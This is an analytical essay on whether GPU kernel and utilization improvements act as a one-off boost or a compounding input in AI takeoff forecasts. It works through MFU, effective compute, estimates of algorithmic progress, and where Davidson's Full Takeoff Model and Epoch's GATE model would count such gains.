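# Kernel and utilization gains in AI takeoff models: one-off boost or compounding input

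## Kernels, utilization and effective compute

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it. The main quantitative models of how long that period might last are the Full Takeoff Model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, and GATE, by the research organization Epoch AI. In both, AI capability depends on how much computing developers can do and how efficiently their software uses it. AI chips deliver only part of the speed on their specification sheets, but better low-level code can recover some of the rest on chips that companies already own. AI systems can now write such code. If they make existing chips run two or three times faster, forecasters have to decide whether this moves their forecast forward by a few months once or speeds up progress from then on.

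### Why chips run below their peak

A kernel is a low-level program that runs one operation on a chip. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, gives examples in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that range from adding two arrays of numbers to matrix multiplication to operations that combine several parts of a neural network. Most AI work runs on GPUs, chips with thousands of arithmetic units. Most of the numbers those units need sit in a larger, slower memory beside them. The kernel determines how to split the job into pieces, when each piece moves out of memory, which units work on it and where the results go. Two kernels that do the same arithmetic can differ severalfold in running time.

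One task in the METR study was to find the position of the smallest value in each column of a block of numbers. An agent running on OpenAI's o1 model wrote a kernel that gave each group of threads eight columns, where a simpler design gives it one, so the chip launched 512 groups instead of 4,096. The kernel ran 2.19 times as fast as the version in PyTorch, the standard programming framework for neural networks. Taking the best result from several models on each task, METR found an average speedup of about 2. The baseline was plain PyTorch on a single chip, whereas the large AI companies start from code that their engineers have already tuned heavily.

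Chip makers state a peak throughput for each chip, which is the most floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, it can do per second. The figure applies to a stated precision, the number of bits used to store each number, because a chip does more operations per second on shorter numbers. Real workloads fall short of this peak for several reasons.

Memory bandwidth can keep a chip below its peak speed. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online guide How To Scale Your Model, lists three limits on any program: the speed of the arithmetic, the bandwidth for moving data, and the amount of memory. Suppose the arithmetic in an operation would take 10 milliseconds at peak speed and moving the data takes 25. The operation then takes at least 25 milliseconds, and the chip averages at most 40 percent of its peak. Doubling the chip's peak speed alone would not shorten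 the operation, and the essay *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* makes the same point about all work limited by data movement. A kernel that moves half as much data could cut the time to 12.5 milliseconds with the same arithmetic.

Chips also lose time waiting for each other. Developers split a large model across many chips, which must then exchange partial results. Once that communication takes longer than the computation, adding chips stops helping much. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs*, a guide to the company's own AI chips, calls such a model communication bound. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead of one common way of splitting a model at 10 to 15 percent on 64 GPUs. It also warns that assigning a job to random machines in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower because of network congestion. Avoiding that slowdown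 requires better scheduling, which kernel improvements don't provide.

Finally, chips sit idle when a training run crashes or when they wait for the next batch of training data, and a restarted run needs time to get back to speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) separates this loss from the rest, reporting that pretraining ran at 21 percent of peak in steady state and 18 percent on average, including warm-up after restarts.

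Those percentages are utilization, which is useful FLOP/s divided by peak FLOP/s. For a single training or inference job, engineers usually call it model FLOP utilization, or MFU:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP per token}}{\text{peak FLOP per second}}$$

Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word). The forward pass uses one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If the run processes 800 tokens per second per chip, each chip does 4.8 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. With a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip (the figure the Beam report uses for its Nvidia B300 GPUs), utilization is 21 percent.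 Faster kernels that raised the rate to 1,600 tokens per second would bring utilization to 43 percent.

The utilization multiplier, *u*, is the ratio of new to old useful throughput on the same chips, which is 2 in the example. It cannot exceed one divided by the starting utilization, so a run that starts at 21 percent can gain at most a factor of about 4.7, and only if its chips never stall.

MFU differs from the "GPU utilization" shown on a monitoring dashboard. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that when memory is the bottleneck, the dashboard figure can stay high while MFU drops. A company can therefore accurately report high GPU utilization and still have a large throughput gain available.

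### Effective compute and the kinds of gain

The idea of combining better software and more hardware in one number goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They estimated how much developers would have had to scale up 2012 models, without other improvements, to match the capabilities of 2018. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and they estimated that each operation achieved 25 times as much. Together, these gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in what they called effective compute.

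For the purpose of placing a kernel gain, it helps to split the hardware part in two:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{throughput per chip} \times \text{software efficiency}$$

Throughput per chip is peak throughput times utilization. Software efficiency is the capability a developer gets from each operation, relative to a base year. Multiplying the two gives effective compute per chip per unit of time, and multiplying that by the length of a training run gives the total per chip.

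Three kinds of gain can raise effective compute. A throughput gain gets more useful operations per second out of the same chip, through better kernels or scheduling. An algorithmic gain reaches the same capability with fewer operations, for example through a better model architecture. A hardware gain increases peak operations per dollar, so the same budget buys more chips or faster ones.

In the same example, a 100-day run on 10,000 chips at 21 percent utilization performs about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kernels that double throughput raise the total to 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or complete the original run in 50 days. An algorithm that halves the operations needed leaves the total at 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but produces a model that would previously have required 8.3 × 10²⁵. Both changes double effective compute, but the chip's specified peak throughput limits the gain from kernels, while the algorithmic gain has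 no comparable known limit.

A faster kernel is a throughput gain, even though kernels are software and people in the field routinely class them with algorithms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described "compute multipliers" that include ways of running a model more efficiently on the underlying hardware, and has guessed that they total about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose author claims no experience of training such models, quotes that passage and suggests that the figure may involve double-counting. Its example is a company at 60 percent utilization that buys more chips, drops to 40 percent because the larger cluster communicates less efficiently, and then works its way back to 60, which is a real 1.5× improvement. An outsider who credits the engineers with 1.5× of algorithmic progress, and also counts all the new chips at the original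 60 percent, has counted the same gain twice. That argument seems right whether or not Amodei's own estimate double-counts.

Changes in numerical precision make software gains hard to separate from hardware gains. When a new chip runs lower-precision numbers faster and engineers get training to work at that precision, the cost of a run falls. Because peak FLOP/s is higher at the new precision, the improvement looks like a hardware gain, even though it also depended on software work. A forecaster needs to use one peak figure, at one precision, throughout.

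### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the FLOP needed to reach a given AI capability. The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 evaluations, on standard collections of text, of language models published between 2012 and 2023. For each model they recorded its publication date, how well it predicted the text, its number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training data. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from *N* and *D*, and let both quantities count for more each year. They took the rate of algorithmic progress from the yearly growth that best fit the data. They found that the required compute halved about every 8 months, a fall of nearly 3× a year, with a 95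 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for the halving time.

That calculation estimates training compute as *C* ≈ 6*ND*, which does not depend on running time or on the number or type of chips. If a developer had trained one of these models with kernels twice as fast, every number in its row of the dataset would be the same.

FlashAttention is a kernel for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token to the others. It computes the exact result while moving less data to and from memory. Ho and colleagues mention it in their introduction among the innovations behind algorithmic progress, and list software frameworks alongside model architectures as sources of improvement, but their measure does not capture the speedup. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its own operation counts miss some advances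 that cut running time and energy "without changing FLOP counts", and gives FlashAttention as an example. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged the same limitation in 2020, writing that their figure for image recognition might be too low partly because they "don't account for gains from increased GPU utilization or improved GPU kernels".

FlashAttention's speedup did not enter Ho and colleagues' trend directly, but some of its benefit may have entered indirectly. Faster attention made it practical to train on longer stretches of text, and a model that sees more context predicts the next word better. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that longer contexts may have lowered error each year by 10 to 60 percent as much as algorithmic progress did. Their compute formula also ignores the extra attention work that long contexts require, so any resulting improvement in prediction would appear in their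 trend without the added compute.

Epoch AI defines progress in the same terms. Its topic page *AI software progress* describes progress as reaching the same capabilities with less computation. In a February 2026 newsletter published by Epoch AI, Anson Ho defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute that a capability requires, and adds that better data may account for more of it than better algorithms do. A faster kernel doesn't meet either definition, because it does the same computation in less time.

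Measures based on cost include gains from kernels and utilization as well as from algorithms. For an image classifier of fixed accuracy, Hernandez and Brown report that the operations needed for training fell 10-fold in four years, while the cost of training in a public contest fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year. The periods differ, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but they attribute the cost reduction to a combination of better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud services and better utilization. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, apply a similar method to the use of finished models. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. They looked only at models that anyone can download and run, to remove the effect of competition, and divided by the fall in chip prices, to remove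 the effect of hardware. They interpret the remaining fall of about 3× a year as a fall in the operations needed. Prices cannot show this, because a provider that uses better kernels to serve twice as many tokens per chip can halve its price, and that saving would be part of the same remainder.

The newest experiment that counts operations is Patel and Han's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained combinations of model designs and text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, and scored them on easy benchmarks. They used the same 6*ND* count, which they say does not capture improvements in inference efficiency. They think work like FlashAttention mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable.

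*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the high end of the estimates. It tracks the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute, and gets 60× from one particular weighting of those levels.

| Estimate | Rate per year | What it counts | Does a faster kernel show? |
|---|---|---|---|
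| Patel and Han | 1.57× (1.49–1.65×) | Parameters × tokens, small runs | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *Origin* | 2.1× | Operations, extrapolated from small runs | No |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× (1.5–64× on updated data) | Parameters × tokens | Only through longer contexts |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *Price* | 3× | Price after removing hardware | Yes |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× (2–50×) | Judgment across studies, all training compute | Not by its definition |
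| MIRI, overall guess | 20× (2–200×) | Estimated training compute | Only through errors in those estimates |

The spread is large, mostly for reasons unrelated to kernels. Published data on training compute is scarce, especially for the later stages of training. Ho also cites a criticism that his 2024 paper may have overstated the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine because it assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given date. In the *Origin* paper, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes, the move to the transformer architecture and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more at larger scale, so part of what looks like steady progress from new algorithms may come from using more compute with old ones.

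The last column of the table matters more for a forecaster than the exact rate. If the operation count comes from parameters and tokens, and the developer uses faster kernels to train a bigger model, the kernel gain appears as growth in physical compute. Some estimates instead infer a run's compute from the chips used, the length of the run and an assumed utilization. If the true utilization is higher, these estimates undercount the operations, and the gain looks like algorithmic progress. A forecast that takes its hardware trend from peak FLOP per dollar and its software trend from operation counts omits the gain unless it includes a separate assumption about utilization.

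Ho and colleagues report that physical compute in training runs had been doubling about every six months, and their software trend doubles every eight. Together, these trends double effective compute about every 3.4 months. If every chip became twice as fast overnight and both trends continued unchanged, forecast milestones would arrive about 3.4 months earlier. A threefold speedup would bring them forward by 5.4 months. If software improved faster, at Epoch's 10× a year, a doubling in chip speed would save only a little over two months.

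Sources disagree on whether kernel gains are a one-off boost or can compound. One view is that peak throughput caps the total gain at a factor of a few, so even excellent kernel work cannot sustain exponential growth. The other is that a kernel gain immediately multiplies the effective compute of every installed chip, without the wait for new factories and data centers, and that the extra compute can go into the research that produces the next gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes the first view and allows for perhaps a further 3× on a fixed setup after the easy improvements are gone. Even that may be too high for large training runs. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the essay, says that reported utilization in such runs varied by less than a factor of two over six years.

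## Where Davidson's Full Takeoff Model counts a throughput gain

In a takeoff model, a faster kernel can give a one-off boost or a compounding one, depending partly on which variable includes the gain. Tom Davidson developed the Full Takeoff Model for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and released it in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch wrote the code and ran the simulations. Davidson's equations have no variable for utilization, so a forecaster has to work out which existing variable already includes it.

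The model's main output is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that a business could make the switch profitably within a year of work.

### From effective compute to years

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson writes the effective compute in the largest training run as a product of three terms:

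$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent on FLOP}$$

Davidson measures software against 2020: if a developer in 2025 gets from one FLOP what took ten FLOP in 2020, software equals 10. Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add:

$$g(\text{effective compute}) = g(\text{software}) + g(\text{FLOP per dollar}) + g(\text{dollars})$$

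Davidson then estimates how far effective compute must grow at that speed. This effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20 percent of them. His best guess is 4 OOMs, from 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he finds anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

The evidence for that number is thin, as Davidson acknowledges. Extrapolations of language models' test scores put the easiest and hardest benchmarks 4 to 5 OOMs apart. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a gap of 1 to 3 OOMs, but it doesn't account for AI being much better at some tasks than at others. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft objects that several of these figures are lower bounds, so averaging them gives too small a gap. That objection seems sound to us for the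 brain-size evidence in particular, since a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers and a person with a low IQ can't.

The simplest version of the result divides the distance to cover, 4 OOMs of effective compute, by the average yearly growth in effective compute. Davidson expects investment to surge once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential. Effective compute then grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year for a while, because developers put a rising share of the world's AI chips into one training run. Growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year once that share reaches its limit. The average is about 0.5 OOMs a year, so 4 OOMs take about 8 years.

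The full simulation models human investment in more detail, which lengthens takeoff from 8 years to 12. It also lets AI take over part of the research and part of the wider economy as it improves, which shortens takeoff to 5 years. Epoch ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameter values (a Monte Carlo analysis). The median takeoff was about 3 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 and a 90th of 12.5. The median is shorter partly because Davidson discarded draws in which AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy, which cut the typical gap to 3.3 OOMs.

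### How research raises software and hardware

Davidson takes his research equations from semi-endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics in which each further improvement takes more research than the last. For software, the relation is

$$S \propto Q^{\,r}, \qquad r = 1.25$$

where *S* is the level of software, *Q* is all the money that developers have spent on software research so far, and *r* is the returns to software research. Each doubling of cumulative spending therefore gives 1.25 doublings of software, a factor of about 2.4.

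The *Takeoff speeds report*, which sets out the model at length, explains the 1.25 figure. Davidson starts from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, which is equivalent to efficiency growing 52 percent a year. He compares this with a separate estimate that research spending on computer vision grew 20 percent a year. Dividing 52 by 20 gives about 2.5. Davidson halves this because researchers get quick feedback on image recognition and would probably progress more slowly on something nobody has built before. He makes the same adjustment in assuming that software currently doubles every 2.5 years. After the "wake up", he expects spending to grow 25 percent a year and software 31 percent, which doubles software every 2.2 years.

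Both numbers are now on the slow side for language models, where Ho and colleagues found that required compute halved every 8 months. Davidson calls the 2.5-year figure conservative, and in the Monte Carlo he lets *r* range from 0.8 to 5.

To decide where a kernel gain belongs in the model, the source of the data behind *r* = 1.25 matters more than the value itself. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so the data leaves kernel work out of the output, although some of the spending counted as input may well have paid for it.

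Hardware follows the same rule with a much larger exponent. Davidson estimates from GPU prices and speeds between 2006 and 2022 that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research doubles FLOP per dollar 5.2 times.

AI enters these equations as a source of research labor. In the simplest version, the yearly research input is

$$I = L^{\,1-f} \times C^{\,f}$$

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and *f* is the fraction of research tasks AI has automated. With a quarter of tasks automated, doubling *C* raises the research input by 19 percent. With none automated, it adds nothing. The complete model, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lays out, uses three functions of a more general kind (with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES), for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In these,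 tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the total more strongly. Epoch's later model, *GATE* (2025), also runs progress through hardware and software research.

### Which term takes a faster kernel

A kernel gain seems to fit most naturally under software. Davidson defines a doubling of software as a change that has exactly the same effect as doubling physical FLOP, and doubling throughput doubles the physical FLOP that a chip delivers. The timing also fits, because he assumes that developers can roll out software improvements immediately across all existing compute, whereas a better chip design has no effect until factories produce the chips.

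Entering the gain as software causes three problems, however. The first is that it leaves out the benefit to experiments. In the model, software research depends on physical compute for experiments as well as on labor. Better software in Davidson's sense doesn't increase that compute, but kernels that are twice as fast effectively do, because researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

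Diminishing returns cause another problem. In the equation for *S*, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last, or about 1.74 times when *r* is 1.25. If a forecaster accounts for the kernel gain by replacing *S* with 2*S*, algorithm researchers' next doubling becomes 1.74 times as hard, as if they had achieved the gain themselves. There is no obvious reason why a faster attention kernel should make better model architectures harder to find.

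Davidson also caps software, and the returns to research worsen as software nears the cap. Kernel gains have a far closer cap, set by the chip's peak throughput.

Entering a kernel gain through FLOP per dollar has different problems. Davidson interprets this variable as FLOP per chip, which a faster kernel does change. But he attributes every increase in it to hardware research, and the model tracks the stock of chips separately from each year's production, so improvements reach only new chips. The gain would take years to spread through the fleet, though existing chips could use the faster kernel much sooner.

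Davidson's derivation of the hardware trend does not use the throughput figure in a footnote to his *Takeoff speeds report*, so that figure does not put realistic utilization into the hardware term. In the footnote, he writes that an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, rents for 1 dollar an hour and produces about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This looks like realized throughput, since it is roughly a third of the chip's peak of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at half precision (16-bit numbers). He uses the figure only to estimate the cost of running a model the size of a human brain, which comes to about 10 dollars an hour.

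Elsewhere in the report, Davidson estimates that the world's discrete GPUs could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year if they ran non-stop with "perfect utilisation". He bases this on an estimate by Drew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The figure is also an input to the model's middle estimate of how far developers can still scale up a single run.

The growth of the hardware term doesn't include utilization gains either. Davidson's long-run data come from Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, *Bio Anchors*, which converts FLOP/s per dollar into FLOP per dollar with a constant factor. Any utilization rate implied by that factor is also constant, so the trend reflects only faster or cheaper chips.

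Utilization does turn up in one place where a reader might not look for it. Davidson splits the dollar term in two:

$$\text{dollars on the largest run} = \text{dollars on FLOP globally} \times \text{fraction of global FLOP in the largest run}$$

Davidson calculates the fraction by dividing the largest run of mid-2022, at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the world total of 2 × 10²⁸, which gives 0.01 percent. The numerator is the number of operations the run needed, while the denominator is what every chip could do without ever stalling, so the fraction includes utilization. If engineers had doubled throughput on the same chips for the same number of days, the run would have performed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the fraction would have risen to 0.02 percent, as if the developer had bought twice as many chips.

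The utilization assumption affects how much room the model leaves for growth. Davidson takes 10 percent of global FLOP as a realistic maximum for one run, for example 30 percent of the world's compute for four months. That equals 10 percent only if the chips run at full speed. At 30 percent utilization, they would deliver 3 percent, and the room for scaling up would shrink by about half an order of magnitude. A simulated run at the cap therefore already includes a threefold gain that engineers would still have to achieve, and multiplying it by a kernel gain would count that gain twice. It is safer to scale the world total down to realized throughput first and then apply the utilization multiplier.

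The correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. Davidson warns that the estimate of global FLOP could easily be wrong by an order of magnitude, which is more than any plausible kernel gain.

| Where a forecaster enters the doubling | Does it reach installed chips at once? | Does it add compute for experiments? | What limits it in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes | No | Ceiling on software |
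| FLOP per dollar | No, only new chips | Yes | Ceiling on FLOP per dollar |
| Fraction of global FLOP in the largest run | Yes, for that run | No | Cap of about 10 percent |

None of the three rows correctly describes a faster kernel. To represent one, a forecaster would have to add a multiplier on all physical compute, covering both old and new chips.

The choice of term would matter even more if the reviewer is right that better algorithms raise the exponent on compute. Davidson instead multiplies hardware by software, so doubling either has the same effect. The reviewer's evidence is a comparison between transformers and an older design, the LSTM, in which a transformer run with N times the compute of a small baseline run is worth an LSTM run with N^1.18 times that compute. By this estimate, doubling a transformer run's physical FLOP multiplies its LSTM-equivalent compute by 2.27, while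 a doubling entered as software multiplies it by 2. The reviewer calculates that from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, Davidson's multiplication would understate the benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers by a factor of about 150. This is one comparison between two architectures, so we wouldn't put much weight on the exponent.

### Training and running

Many kernel gains apply only to running finished models or only to training new ones. In Davidson's account, effective compute works through two feedback loops. Using more of it in the largest training run yields AI that can perform more tasks, while using more of it to run AI yields more copies working on each task. A kernel gain that only doubles serving speed therefore doubles the number of copies but leaves the largest training run the same size.

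Davidson notes that software for training AI and software for running it could improve at different rates, for instance if a new algorithm cuts the FLOP needed to train an AI but not to run it. The *Takeoff speeds report* treats them as one quantity for ease of exposition, and Davidson left a "TODO" where he meant to describe what the model does. A forecaster with a serving-only gain should therefore apply it to *C* in the research equation and not to the training run.

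A throughput gain in serving probably matters less than one in training. Davidson finds that the compute for running AI rarely holds back automation, because by the time a developer can train a capable enough system, there is usually enough compute to run many copies of it. That conclusion depends on his high training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP. He cautions that if AGI takes very little compute to train, running enough copies could become the constraint, and faster serving kernels would then matter more.

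### What a doubling does to the length of takeoff

A kernel gain shortens takeoff only if it arrives during takeoff. If throughput doubles before AI can automate 20 percent of tasks, the 20 percent and 100 percent milestones both come sooner, and the time between them barely changes.

A toy calculation by Davidson gives a sense of scale for a gain that arrives in between. It models progress as movement along a line from 1 to 0. Without AI automation, the speed is constant at 1. With automation, the speed is one divided by the remaining distance, so progress accelerates toward the end. Takeoff covers the last 0.8 of the line, which takes 0.8 units of time without automation and 0.32 with it. Automation therefore makes takeoff 2.5 times as fast, the same speedup as in the full simulation.

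If the 0.8 units equal the simulation's 12 years without automation, takeoff with automation lasts 4.8 years, close to the best-guess result of 5. A doubling of throughput is 0.30 OOMs, or 7.5 percent of a 4-OOM gap. It saves about 8 months if it arrives at the start of takeoff, 4 months if it arrives halfway across the gap, and about three weeks if it arrives with half an OOM to go. The saving shrinks because effective compute grows faster as takeoff proceeds.

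These figures assume that the doubling applies to all compute, and they use Davidson's slow trends. At the rates Ho and colleagues measured, effective compute doubles every 3.4 months even before AI speeds up research, so the saving at the start of takeoff would be less than half as large.

The calculation also leaves out any effect of the extra compute on later research. Davidson thinks that once AI can do all the research, a self-sustaining acceleration of software progress is more likely than not, even on a fixed stock of chips.

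### Whether a utilization jump is a discontinuity

Davidson assumes that AI capabilities improve continuously as developers add compute and research. He lists this among the model's limitations, because takeoff could be fast even across a wide gap if progress came in jumps. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimates about a 6 percent chance of a substantial discontinuity around the human range of ability, which he defines as more than ten years of progress at previous rates on a single occasion.

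Davidson puts the probability of a takeoff in under a year without a discontinuity at about 15 percent, mostly from cases where the gap is small and developers rapidly raise the share of chips used in one training run. His overall probability of a takeoff that short is about 25 percent. The difference matches the roughly 10 percentage points he adds to the Monte Carlo results, mostly to account for sudden jumps in capability. He also lengthens takeoff by about 30 percent to allow for delays in deploying AI and for practical work that the model omits.

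A kernel gain is too small to meet Davidson's definition. If software doubles every 2.5 years, ten years of progress is a factor of 16, which kernels could deliver only on chips that start below about 6 percent utilization. If "progress" means all of effective compute, the required gain is far larger. The trends in *Bio Anchors* add 0.26 to 0.36 OOMs a year, or a factor of 400 to 4,000 over ten years. A threefold kernel gain equals about four years of software progress at Davidson's assumed rate, and a little over one year at the rate Ho and colleagues found.

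A kernel gain also differs from Davidson's discontinuity, which is a sudden leap in what AI can do while compute and research grow steadily. The reviewer describes a similar leap when suggesting that a new prompting technique or architecture could push AI "over the finish line". With a kernel gain, the compute itself jumps and capability responds as smoothly as before. Forecasters should therefore not assume that Davidson's 6 percent, or his extra 10 points, already covers kernel gains.

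In the closest parallel in Davidson's work, which he counts as continuous, one large actor buys most of a year's output from Nvidia or the chipmaker TSMC and trains a model with 100 times the compute of any before it. That is an increase of 2 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for a two- to threefold kernel gain. Davidson also worries that his model is too conservative because hardware research spending grows faster after the "wake up" but doesn't jump. He evidently has no objection in principle to a one-time jump in inputs.

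How much such a step matters depends on the size of the gap. A threefold gain covers 12 percent of a 4-OOM gap but almost half of a 1-OOM gap, and most takeoffs of under a year come from small gaps. In those runs, the gain would have to be running on the chips within months to count.

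## Where Epoch's GATE model counts a throughput gain

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has no variable for utilization either. Epoch AI released it in March 2025 with an online version that has adjustable settings. Like Davidson's model, GATE converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can perform, and then adds the rest of the economy. A single imaginary planner splits each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research to make people as well off as possible over time.

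### How GATE builds up effective compute

Effective compute, *C*, is the physical compute of all installed chips times software efficiency:

$$C = \tilde{Q} \times S$$

*Q̃* is the number of operations the chips can do in a year. Epoch calls this "usable" compute, but adjusts it only for heat, not for utilization. Epoch caps the world's computing at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, because more than that would use over 1 percent of the Earth's energy budget. At the starting stock of about 10²⁸ FLOP a year, the cap reduces usable compute by one part in 20 billion.

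*S* is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025 and grows according to

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta_S \; S^{-\phi_S} \; I_S^{\,\lambda_S} \times \frac{\log S^{\max} - \log S}{\log S^{\max} - \log S(0)}$$

The left side is the growth rate of *S*. *I*_S is yearly spending on software research, and its exponent λ_S is 0.14, so doubling the spending raises the growth rate by only 10 percent. The exponent φ_S represents ideas getting harder to find. The technical paper sets it to 0.32, so each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by 20 percent. The constant θ_S scales the result to match the growth observed today.

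The fraction at the end slows growth as *S* nears its maximum, which Epoch sets to 10⁴ by default. The fraction starts at 1 and falls by 0.25 for every tenfold increase in *S*, so growth is at half speed when *S* reaches 100 and stops at 10⁴. Hardware efficiency, *H*, is the number of operations per year that a dollar's worth of new chips can do, and it follows an equation of the same form.

These pieces combine in the equation for how effective compute changes over time:

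$$\dot C = C\,\frac{\dot S}{S} \;-\; \delta_Q\, C \;+\; I_q\, H\, S$$

In the first term, software growth multiplies all of *C*, so every installed chip benefits. The second term removes the 30 percent of chips that fail each year. Epoch takes that rate from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average. The last term adds new chips, which have the hardware efficiency of the year the planner buys them and run current software. *I*_q is what remains of the chip budget after "adjustment costs", Epoch's term for the extra expense of expanding chip production quickly.

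With GATE's default settings, if the planner spent 200 billion dollars a year on chips (Epoch's estimate for 2024), software would initially add about 0.7 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP a year, failures would remove 0.3 × 10²⁸ and new chips would add 1.3 × 10²⁸.

Hardware gains appear only in the last term. Doubling *H* would not change the installed chips, half of which would take over two years to fail, whereas doubling *S* would immediately double effective compute.

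### Instant retrofits, gradual gains

GATE's software term correctly covers chips that companies already own, since a faster kernel works on those chips too. However, GATE applies every improvement in *S* to the whole fleet at once, whereas companies need time to install new kernels.

In GATE, however, a gain cannot arrive suddenly, because *S* changes only through its growth equation, where spending has a weak effect. For spending alone to double *S* in three months, software research spending would have to rise to about 18,600 times its starting level, from 5 billion to 93 trillion dollars a year. That is most of the model's world output of 110 trillion dollars. Diminishing returns would push the required spending higher.

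AI capability responds even more smoothly. Epoch treats all training as one continuous run, and the planner keeps adding compute to it. If throughput doubled overnight, only later additions to the run would double. Suppose the run's total had been doubling every six months, the pace that Ho and colleagues report for physical compute. Six months after the jump, the total would be 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been, and after a year 1.75 times. A real developer could start a new run and get the full factor of 2 from the first day. Epoch's simplification matters little when compute grows smoothly, the case Epoch had in mind, but it delays the effect of a one-time jump.

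Epoch also solves the model in one-year steps by default, which are too long to show a kernel gain spreading through a company over a few months.

### Where the numbers come from

Epoch starts GATE's software growth at 70 percent a year. According to its online documentation, Epoch based this on three estimates of how long software efficiency takes to double: 16 months for image classifiers (Hernandez and Brown), 9 months for computer vision (Erdil and Besiroglu), and 8 months for language models (Ho and colleagues). Epoch chose the slowest, reasoning that progress toward automating every task is probably slower than progress on a narrow benchmark. That seems reasonable. At this rate, a twofold throughput gain equals a little over a year of software progress at the start of the model.

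Davidson converted the same 16-month doubling time into 52 percent a year. Both conversions are valid, since 52 percent is the continuous rate and 68 percent is the growth from one year to the next. But Epoch's equation uses the continuous rate, so 70 percent doubles *S* in 12 months rather than 16. Epoch's hardware figure of 27.5 percent is the continuous rate for a doubling every 2.5 years. If the yearly steps apply both figures as simple percentages, software doubles in about 16 months as intended, but hardware takes 2.9 years. Either way, one of the two rates is somewhat off.

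The exponent on spending, 0.14, is the product of two estimates. A study of the chess program Stockfish suggested an exponent of about 0.4 for research labor, and Epoch multiplies this by 0.35 because labor grows less than proportionally with spending.

The exponent for ideas getting harder to find, φ_S, should then equal λ_S divided by the returns to software research, *r*. Epoch sets *r* to 1.25, the same value as Davidson. However, the technical paper divides 0.4 by 1.25 to get a φ_S of 0.32, leaving out the factor of 0.35, apparently by mistake. With a λ_S of 0.14, that φ_S gives returns of only 0.44. The online documentation lists returns of 1.25 and a spending exponent of 0.14, which together imply a φ_S of about 0.11.

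Several other values also differ between the technical paper's table, its text and the online documentation:

| Setting | Paper's table | Paper's text | Online documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum *S* | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10⁴ |
| Plausible range for maximum *S* | 50 to 10⁸ | 50 to 10⁸ | 100 to 10¹² |
| Initial software research spending | $5 billion | $10 billion in the heading, $5 billion in the calculation | $5 billion |
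| Spending exponent, λ_S | 0.0625 (range 0.14 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ideas getting harder to find, φ_S | 0.32 | 0.32 | about 0.11 (implied) |

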